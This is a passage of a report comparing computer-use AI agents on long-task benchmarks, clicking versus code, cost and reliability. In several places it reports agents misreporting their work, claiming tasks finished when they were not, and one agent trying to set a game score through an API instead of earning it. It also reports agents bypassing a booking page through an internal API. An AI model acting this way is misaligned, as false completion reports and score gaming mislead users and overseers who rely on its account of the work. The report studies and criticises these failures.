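6. It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents and submitted the claim.

The attempt took 493 steps, seven short of the limit. The agent read the expense codes at step 9 and began filling in the new claim at about step 290, so it had to retain the codes or be able to find them again for most of the attempt.

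The claim earned a partial score of 0.76. The agent made mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments, so the attempt counts as a failure under the binary score. Both scores are useful here because the agent did most of the work, but a finance office could still reject the claim, and the user would have to find the mistakes before fixing them.

Steel, a website that tracks published results, ranks systems by the partial score because that score separates them better. Epoch AI charts the binary score, which is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it afterward.

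### The first results

XLANG Lab ran the models below on the June release of the tasks, with a limit of 500 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both the judge and the simulated user.

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
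| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |

The top three could send several actions before receiving the next screenshot. This let Opus 4.8 make 482 tool calls per task in 103 steps. Its binary score was 18.5% when it had to send one action at a time.

The benchmark has so few tasks that small differences in score mean little. The 95% margin of error for Opus 4.8's binary score is about 7.6 percentage points, and its lead over Opus 4.7 amounts to about three tasks. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 for each task it completed ($72.40 per attempt ÷ 0.206).

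Giving models more steps barely increased the number of tasks they completed. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, hosted by project partner Snorkel AI, Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 39.8% with 300 steps to 49.1% with 500, but its binary score rose only from 13.0% to 13.9%, or one more task. GPT-5.5's binary score was 13.0% with 150, 300 or 500 steps. It ran out of steps or time in only one of its 108 attempts. In 90 others, it stopped too early or wrongly reported that it had finished.

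### Where the agents went wrong

The models could usually click the right button or write a working script. They failed more often because they lost track of the overall task, and sometimes they forgot a requirement stated in the instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule.

They also missed information that arrived later. In one task, an accountant wants a purchase-order form filled in according to rules that a manager has posted in TeamChat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later she raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once will fill in the form according to outdated rules. Opus 4.7 missed a late approval for one of the items, and GPT-5.5 overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

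Some agents guessed or carried on when they should have asked the user. In a visa application task, the bank certificate shows $12,000, but the applicant needs $18,000. Weaker models submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and checked it before submitting.

The models were also weak at checking their own work. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of each model's activity. In a task to rebuild a support bracket in FreeCAD, an engineering design program, one agent revised its model several times and produced a part that looked plausible. But the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the attempt scored 0.35.

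A few tasks were hard for a simpler reason. On a hotel booking site, a pop-up keeps moving. A person can follow it with the mouse and close it, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. Better planning doesn't help, although an agent can sometimes get around the pop-up another way.

Some lost points were not the agent's fault. Opus 4.7, for example, lost some in the visa task because of a problem in the checker. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label the attempts, including its own, and people verified the labels. GPT-5.5 labeled 43 of Opus 4.7's 108 attempts and 46 of its own as failures that plausibly involved a mismatch between what the agent had done and what the system recorded. These figures suggest that the first binary scores were somewhat too low. They don't show how many more tasks the models should have passed, because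 expired logins and environments that reset themselves also count as mismatches, and an attempt can have several faults at once.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Part of the difficulty comes from length alone. As in the ten-click example for GPT-6 Astra, if a single mistake ruins the task, an agent with a success rate of *p* per action completes *n* actions with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per action, this gives

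30 actions: 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

318 actions: 0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 4%

The formula also gives the success rate per action implied by a model's overall score. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks when it made one call at a time, averaging 318 calls per task. That corresponds to a success rate of 0.139^(1/318) ≈ 99.4% per action. At that rate, a model would complete 83% of tasks that take 30 actions, and leading models did score 79–83% on the original OSWorld. A model can therefore pass most of a short test and fail most of a long one with the same success rate per action.

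However, the match is partly luck, because the formula fits poorly within OSWorld 2.0. The table shows binary scores grouped by how long a person would need to do the task.

| Time for a person | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
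| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Under the formula, doubling the number of actions squares the chance of success, so 20% becomes 4%. Opus 4.7's score barely changed between the first two rows. The time a person needs is only a rough guide to the number of actions, but the table still shows that the shortest tasks were much harder than the formula implies and that doubling the length lowered the score by less than it implies.

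One reason is that many mistakes, such as a missed click, don't ruin a task. Others, such as misunderstanding the rules at the start, can't be undone by later care, and they can ruin a short task as easily as a long one. Some short tasks also require things that current agents do badly, such as closing the moving pop-up. Only 11% of the tasks that a person could do in under 30 minutes were easy for the agents, meaning the models' average partial score was above 0.7.

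Checkpoints don't fail independently either. If an agent had a 70% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, and each result had no connection to the others, it would pass all of them with probability

0.7²⁷ ≈ 0.00007

or about once in 15,000 tasks. Yet in one run on Snorkel's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 68.3% and a binary score of 31.4%. Some tasks are simply easier for a model than others, and within a task the checkpoints tend to stand or fall together. An agent that misreads the travel rules may get the code wrong on every line of an expense claim, while one that understands them gets every line right.

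The two scores together also show how far the agent got in the tasks it failed:

(68.3 − 31.4) ÷ (100 − 31.4) ≈ 54%

Opus 5 completed nearly a third of the tasks and earned a little over half of the points on the others. Its partial score of 68% could be misread as meaning that it did two thirds of every task.

### Later scores

Scores rose quickly after June. The table below shows several later results, with XLANG Lab's first result for Opus 4.8 at the top. Dashes mark details that Steel and OpenAI do not list.

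| System | Partial | Binary | Tasks | Grader | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release, all 108 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | XLANG Lab, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – | – | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified | Claude Opus 4.8, modified grading | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – | August release, offline tasks | – | OpenAI, best effort setting |
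| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | August release, offline tasks | – | OpenAI, best effort setting |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | August release, offline tasks | Official evaluator | Google, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release | – | Meta, in its own harness |
| Simular's Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | – | – | Simular, at $15.70 per task |

The offline tasks work without internet access. OSWorld 2.0 warns that scores are comparable only within the same release. Each release has a fixed version number, and changes go into a new release instead of the old one.

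Claude Opus 5's scores show how much the set-up matters. Besides the 70.6% in the table, it scored 70.2% on the offline tasks under the official settings. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, which Vellum reproduces, lists it at 75.4%. Snorkel's leaderboard lists it twice at maximum effort, with partial scores of 68.3% and 77.7% and binary scores of 31.4% and 44.3%. The higher binary score, 44.33% before rounding, doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108, so that run may have left out some tasks or combined several attempts.

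These differences are larger than most of the gaps between rival models. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, are about level when each is compared with Opus 5. Fable 5.1 is 2.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in Anthropic's table, and Astra is 2.4 points ahead of it in OpenAI's. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it is fairer than comparing their scores of 77.9% and 72.6% directly, which would put Fable 5.1 ahead by 5.3 points.

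In launch tables, figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. A single row can therefore mix results from different set-ups, and readers may not notice unless a footnote explains the differences, as OpenAI's does.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the June release, but its agent could run typed commands through a separate tool as well as click. Qwen 3.7-Plus served as the agent, the judge and the simulated user. The paper's scores can show whether the new harness helps that model, but they shouldn't be ranked alongside other results.

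Even on one leaderboard, the ranking can depend on which score is used. With its effort set to "high", Opus 5 completed 36.9% of the tasks and had a partial score of 68.9%. At the next higher setting, it completed 33.3% and had a partial score of 73.1%. The drop in completed tasks could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher partial score means more completed tasks. OpenAI's announcement gave only partial scores for Astra and Sol, so it doesn't show how many tasks either model completed.

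OpenAI estimates from simulations of the models' speed that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. Forty minutes is less than half the time a person needs for the median task in the full test. But Astra missed more than a quarter of the points, and the estimate doesn't include the time a person would spend finding and fixing its mistakes.

Costs have also fallen, according to developers' own figures. At $15.70 per attempt, Simular's agent would cost about $56 per completed task, compared with about $350 for Opus 4.8 in June. Simular helped build the test and reported this result itself.

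### Agents' Last Exam

A second test of long professional tasks, Agents' Last Exam, has similar problems with versions. Researchers at UC Berkeley co-lead the project, which covers 55 fields of work. One task is to lay out a circuit board, and another is to calculate legal fees from a billing register. Programs grade the results against hidden reference answers, without using a language model as a judge.

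It tests computer use less than OSWorld 2.0 does. Agents can use code, typed commands and APIs as well as the screen, and graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0*.

The organisers plan to replace the public tasks about every six months so that models can't learn the answers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists 147 public tasks for the first version, and its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 for the newer one. Both versions use a pass rate, which counts only completed tasks, and a score that includes partial credit.

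| Model | First version: pass rate | First version: score | v1.1: pass rate | v1.1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Astra thus has four different scores on what people may call the same test, from 34.2% to 73.1%. OpenAI's launch table gives 59.3% without naming the measure. This matches the partial-credit score on the first version, so the 42.6% on v1.1 is not evidence that Astra got worse.

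The models also ran in different harnesses, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and Astra in Codex. On v1.1, Astra passed 52 tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 53. Astra ran for 80 hours in total, or about 39 minutes per task, while Opus 5.5 ran for 177 hours, or about 87 minutes per task. For someone waiting for the result, the difference in running time matters more than the one-task difference in score.

In the newest results on Snorkel's *OSWorld 2.0* page, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on v1.1 with a pass rate of 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. First and third place are one task apart, and all three models failed more than half of the tasks.

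## Clicking compared with code in office work

An agent can do many office jobs either by clicking or by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) compares the two on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best models scored 98% by clicking and two to three points higher with code, which cost a half to a third as much. The main reason to use clicking is that some software can't be operated through code.

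### One interface for all software

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman told reporters that the field had been "bottlenecked over this gigantic era by people writing connectors", according to Franzen. A connector links an AI model to one program, usually through the program's API. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called the previous two years a "connector era". A model couldn't use a program until someone wrote a connector for it, even if people could already use that program. With a connector, the model could still do only what the API allowed, and it couldn't use programs that had no API. Brockman said Astra was "almost this universal connector".

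The argument for clicking is strong because software makers already maintain an interface for people, and it has to cover nearly everything their customers do. A model that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard can work through that interface without the maker's help. Getting better at clicking also helps the model in every program, while developers have to write a separate connector for each one.

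Brockman also said that Astra can do "anything a human can do with a computer without an API" (quoted in Kim, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential*). That goes too far, because an agent with access to a program can still use it badly, and Astra missed more than a quarter of the points on OSWorld 2.0.

He accepted that companies would still need guardrails and a record of what their agents do. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* rates APIs as easier to secure, because a company can grant access to one function at a time, such as letting an agent read invoices but not pay them. An agent that works through the screen can usually do whatever the logged-in user can.

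### The case for code

The rival view is that an agent should write code and call APIs wherever it can. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested this on 729 tasks in three business platforms. One of these was made by their employer, ServiceNow. They compared three kinds of agent, each running on the same four models:

- A web agent used a browser, with both screenshots and page structure.
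- A terminal agent wrote commands and code that called the platform's API.
- A connector agent chose from a list of ready-made tools. These used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI models to other software.

The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

| Model | Web agent | Terminal agent | Connector agent |
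|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

With three of the four models, the web and terminal agents were about equally successful, but the web agents cost two to six times as much. With Gemini, the terminal agent was more successful and cost about an eighth as much. Web agents are expensive mainly because they process a large page description or screenshot at each step.

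The connector agents' poor results support half of Brockman's complaint, since narrow connectors do hold agents back. One agent had to order an iPad Pro and found it in the catalogue, but it had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. On ServiceNow, agents with 83 narrow tools completed at most 18.5% of the tasks. On another platform, ERPNext, agents with seven general tools completed more than half. Replacing the list of tools with a single tool that could make any API call closed nearly the whole gap. Where a good API exists, unrestricted access to it solves the problem more cheaply than a screen does.

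Other comparisons are less favorable to code. In *OpenComputer* (2026), two agents that worked through the screen completed 73% and 75% of 343 desktop tasks, more than an agent limited to typed commands. The typed-command agent was faster, taking 141 seconds per task compared with 288 and 622 for the screen agents. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* also cites a newer test, ApprenticeBench, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

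In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every agent that used typed commands beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks. But the researchers picked tasks that suited typed commands. The screen agents also ran on small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the best command agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

### The test in Excel, Word and PowerPoint

The experiment by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is better evidence about office work. The same models did the same tasks with code and by clicking in a browser. Each task came with a short brief and Office files in a real OneDrive folder. In the browser, the models edited the files in the web versions of the Office programs. They had to rely on screenshots and could not read the page structure or open the files directly.

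In a simplified example, the task is to enter the June total in cell C5 of a list of supplies. The model clicks on the cell, types 200, presses Enter and finishes. A program then checks whether, in the saved file, C5 shows 200 and the other cells are unchanged. The real tasks were longer. Most allowed 120 turns, and a model could send several actions in one turn.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These are partial scores, not shares of tasks completed in full. Most of the lost points came from two tasks in which the model had to follow a drawn line. Opus lost no points on the other 50, so its average on those two was about

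(52 × 98 − 50 × 100) ÷ 2 = 48%

or between 35% and 61%, allowing for rounding. On the other 50 tasks, Astra scored 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%. The ranking of the top four therefore depends almost entirely on how well they follow a line.

Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to tell the best models apart. Its claim that this work is "solved" is reasonable for short, clearly described jobs in three common programs. The claim doesn't hold for jobs that take hours, since leading models still fail more than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

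### What clicking costs

To compare clicking with code, Artificial Analysis took away the browser and let the models run code and view images. The briefs and files stayed the same.

| Model | Cost per attempt in the browser | Cost per attempt with code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 | 3.1 |

Code is probably cheaper because one script can replace many clicks and screenshots. That would also explain why the cost gap was wider on another set of 25 banking tasks, which had a median of ten source files each. On those tasks, code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna.

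The choice of model affected cost even more than the choice between clicking and code. Terra in the browser cost less than a fifth as much as Opus with code. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026), Brockman argued that customers should compare prices per task, not per token. By that measure, Opus cost 17 times as much as Terra when both used the browser, for the same 98% score.

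An agent can edit Office files with code straight away, but for many other programs someone would first have to build a connection. Suppose that costs $5,000 and then saves as much per task as code did here:

Terra: $5,000 ÷ ($0.17 − $0.087) ≈ 60,000 tasks

Opus: $5,000 ÷ ($2.90 − $0.94) ≈ 2,600 tasks

With a cheap model, a company would need to run a great many short tasks before the connection paid for itself. It would pay for itself much sooner on long tasks, where clicking costs more.

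Clicking no longer has to be slow. Artificial Analysis estimates 1.5 minutes per browser task for Astra and Sol, 7.8 for Opus and 60.4 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. These estimates include only the time a model takes to produce its output, not the time spent waiting for pages to load.

### Misread values and false reports

Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points through errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen was the main weakness across the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, causing between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. For example, a model can misread one digit of a price and type the wrong number into the right cell. Operator had similar trouble in 2025 when copying a genome sequence from the screen. Code avoids this problem when it takes the value directly from the file.

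The models also rarely reported problems with their work. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the models reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation, such as an unfinished part.

A report of success is therefore weak evidence that the file is correct. The 400 attempts don't include any with full marks, so 87% is not the share of all reports that were false. Many of the false reports were probably honest mistakes, since a model that has misread a digit may see no sign of a problem.

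Repeating the task often doesn't reveal the error. For Terra, Luna, Haiku and MiMo, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt, and comparing attempts can't expose a mistake that they all contain. The other losses were on items that the model got right at least once, so a comparison could catch some of those, but the user would have to pay for every attempt.

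### Do agents avoid the interface?

Five months earlier, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) had argued that agents mostly avoid the interface and don't generalize to real work on a screen. Steelman Labs is a start-up building a different kind of agent, so it has a stake in this conclusion. The paper's examples come from OSWorld 2.0. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found an internal API and sent the reservation through it. In a game task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the score to 150 through an API instead of earning it.

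Steelman Labs thinks agents do this because they can't use an interface as well as a person can. They use a lot of expensive reasoning to avoid simple clicks. The company calls larger models and more tokens a "dead end", and proposes a separate, fast system to control the mouse while a larger model plans.

In the later office test, the agents had no code tools and had to work through the interface, yet the best scored 98%, and several lost no points to clicking or typing. An agent that chooses code may therefore still be able to click well. The result is also evidence against the "dead end" claim, because these agents still worked from screenshots, with one general model both planning and clicking.

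Steelman Labs also expected direct clicking to be cheaper than a workaround, but code was cheaper for office files. The comparison isn't quite fair to the company, because finding a website's hidden API is harder than editing a spreadsheet with code, and because the company had in mind a faster way of clicking than today's models use.

Other parts of the criticism still apply. Office programs wait for user input, so the test doesn't show whether an agent can react in time when the screen keeps changing. Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that people complete more than 95% of the time and models complete far less often. Excel, Word and PowerPoint are also among the world's most familiar programs, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how well an agent can use unfamiliar software.

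Workarounds can cause trouble too. An agent might book a hotel room through the site's internal API, which the developers didn't design for outsiders. The user may not care how the agent books the room, but the booking page may check the dates or show the cancellation terms first, and an agent that bypasses the page could miss both.

### Mixing tools with clicks

An agent that can both click and call tools must decide when to use each. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to the original OSWorld and let models choose between a tool and a click at every step. Installing an extension in VS Code, for instance, takes at least four actions on the screen but only one with the right tool. The researchers judged that tools could make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient. The results below are for a limit of 50 steps.

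| Model | Score, clicks only | Score, clicks and tools | Average steps, clicks only | Average steps, clicks and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |

Tools roughly doubled the scores of Gemini and o3, which were poor at clicking in this set-up. Claude gained much less, though it needed fewer steps. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because o3 produced some of the candidate tools by solving OSWorld's own tasks. However, reviewers removed tools that were useful for only one task.

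Jia and colleagues concluded that models use tools too little, because the highest "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3%. But this rate counts only tasks that the model completed, so it can never be higher than the success rate. Claude completed 42.4% of the tasks where a tool would help, and 35.3% with a tool:

35.3 ÷ 42.4 ≈ 83%

Claude usually used a tool in the tasks it succeeded at. That rate doesn't measure how often it tried tools in the tasks it failed.

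Combining several tools was harder. Of the tasks that called for four tool uses, Claude completed none by clicking alone and 16.7% with tools. Gemini's score with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when it could choose from all 158 tools instead of only those for the current program.

Combining clicks and code can still work better than using either alone. On OSWorld's office tasks, *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) reports scores of 77.6% for a mixed system, 68.9% for clicks only and 55.6% for code only. On the paper's own office tasks, which are longer, code did better than clicks.

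The benefit also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Bechard and colleagues found 55 ServiceNow tasks that only the terminal agent completed and 51 that only the web agent completed. Always choosing the right agent would have raised the success rate from about 73% to 89%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since some tasks would have turned out differently if the same agent had tried again.

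When Sonnet had both a terminal and a browser, it completed only 72.1% of the tasks. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, despite instructions to prefer the terminal for working with data, and cost almost four times as much as the terminal agent. Opus 4.6 completed 83.0% of the tasks with both tools, compared with 79.1% with only the terminal.

### When only the screen will do

The case for clicking is clearest with old or proprietary software that has no usable API. But a click is less exact than an API call, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains. Its effect can depend on which window is active, whether a page has finished loading, or whether a notification has just appeared.

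Even a good API may leave out some of a program's functions. ServiceNow has a drag-and-drop editor for building automated workflows, but its public APIs offer no reliable way to build them. ServiceNow also lets an administrator act as a different user, which the web agent did in two clicks. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and received a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature depends on browser cookies.

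Reading a figure from a dashboard chart is a less clear case. A terminal agent can recalculate the figure from the underlying data, although the chart may round it differently. The web agent can read the figure directly, but it was no more accurate than the terminal agent on these tasks.

Bechard and colleagues recommend starting with code and using the browser only for tasks like these. They also want software makers to give agents an API for everything a person can do on the screen. That would reduce the need for clicking in new software, but not in old programs that nobody updates.

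## What unreliable agents do to their users

An average success rate is a poor guide for someone who wants to hand over a particular job. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts in a test may always do nine jobs out of ten correctly and always fail at the tenth, so its user soon learns which job to keep. Another agent with the same average may fail at each job one time in ten, and its user has to check all of its work.

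The damage also depends on how the agent fails. The user loses a few minutes if it gives up on a booking, but may lose the fare if it books the wrong flight.

### Succeeding every time

Researchers can tell these cases apart by repeating each task. The arithmetic is the same as for the actions in a long task: if the attempts are independent, a success rate of *p* gives *k* successes in a row with probability *p*^*k*. For a daily job that the agent gets right 90% of the time, the chance of a working week without a failure is

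0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The measure *pass^k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all *k* attempts, averaged over the tasks in a test. With five attempts, it would be 59% for an agent that succeeds at every task 90% of the time, but 90% for an agent that always succeeds at nine out of ten tasks and always fails the other.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents repeatedly on OSWorld's tasks. Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. On about 42% of the tasks, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

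In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, with more repetitions but without a screen. They gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. The agents talked to a simulated user and called tools to look up and change records. A program then checked the records for wrong, missing or extra changes.

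| Model | Test | Attempts per task | Average success | Tasks completed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | OSWorld | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Business tasks | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Business tasks | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Business tasks | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
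| Qwen3.8-27B | Business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Astra had more than twice as many tasks that it completed on every attempt. About 80% of Astra's successful attempts were on tasks it never failed (46.9 ÷ 58.3), compared with 31% for Kimi K3. After seeing one success, a user therefore has much more reason to trust Astra with the same task again than Kimi K3. Astra also matches Opus 5 on this measure, although its average is eight points lower.

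Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but retrying would help users less than this figure suggests, because they would have to know which attempt had succeeded. Real jobs are also harder to repeat than these tests, which restore exactly the same starting state each time. An expense claim, for example, will have different receipts from one week to the next.

Reliability seems to have improved more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five attempts per task. They used GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Neither works through a screen. For each task, they scored the consistency of the outcome as

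consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability.

The researchers combined this with other measures, such as whether the agent can handle a reworded request. Over two years, the combined score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose a great deal. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more consistent, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measures is partly subjective, and the τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks. Their newest models were also older than Astra and Opus 5, so reliability may have improved since.

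They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Recent models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate than earlier models' was. But on GAIA, the models did not get better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and users would need that distinction to decide which results to check.

### Why attempts differ

Language models choose their words partly at random, and turning this randomness off does not always make an agent more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried it with three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even without this randomness, small differences in the environment remain. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between attempts, the share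 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Vague instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the checkers required. In a separate experiment, they kept the original wording and let the agent retry a failed task up to five times, either without explaining the failure or with feedback from a simulated user. The table shows the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

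| Set-up | GPT-5 with Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clear instruction worked about as well as several retries with a vague one. Some of the gain from clearer instructions probably comes from flaws in OSWorld, since a few of its checkers require things its instructions never mention. Retrying was also easier than it is in real life, because the simulated user had information from the checker, while a real user first has to notice that something is wrong.

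An agent may also pick a different plan each time, and some plans are more fragile than others. The researchers drew up a plan for each task from earlier attempts and gave it to the agent for later ones. After two rounds, GPT-5's figure with clear instructions rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude did not improve because it prefers to write code, which can change things that don't appear in the screenshots used to write the feedback.

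### People's ratings on their own tasks

OSWorld's authors chose its tasks, and programs grade the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, let people do both. A user of their website went through these steps:

1. Choose a Windows or Ubuntu machine and set it up, for example by uploading a file or opening a web page.
2. Write a task.
3. Watch two unnamed agents attempt it on identical machines.
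4. Pick the better agent, or call it a tie, and mark whether each one did the task correctly.

The website revealed the agents' names only after the vote. The researchers kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents, and turned them into *Elo scores*, a rating system best known from chess. The gap between two scores gives the chance that people prefer the higher-rated agent:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

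Claude Sonnet 4 scored 103 points higher than Operator, so people would prefer it of the two about 64% of the time. The table shows seven of the agents. The last column ranks the five for which the study gives a place on OSWorld.

| Arena rank | Agent | Elo score | Judged correct | OSWorld order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 1 |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 3 |
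| 3 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 2 |
| 4 | Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 4 |
| 5 | CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | – |
| 7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 5 |
| 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% | – |

The researchers call the differences from other tests "striking ranking reversals". That phrase is a little strong for OSWorld, where only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swapped places. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on the rest, which probably explains the swap. The differences were larger for the web tests, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, where Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 both beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though people preferred Claude.

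CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, fell the most. It had completed 60.1% of OSWorld-Verified, a record when its developers reported it, but people judged only 41.8% of its attempts correct. It did well on technical jobs such as fixing code. On everyday tasks it often used code where clicking would have worked better, and the errors this caused didn't show in the recording. The 41.8% figure comes from only 110 votes and could be off by about nine points either way, but even nine points more would leave it below 60.1%.

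People's requests averaged about 17 words and were vaguer than the instructions in earlier tests. Apart from ordinary misclicks and bad plans, the failures were mainly of these kinds:

- **Forgetting.** Agents lost track of a long or repetitive job, such as converting several files or compiling a season's statistics.
- **Guessing.** When a request left out a file's location, many agents tried something instead of asking.
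- **Clumsy editing.** Agents scrolled badly, clicked on things that weren't buttons, or added new text after the old text instead of replacing it.

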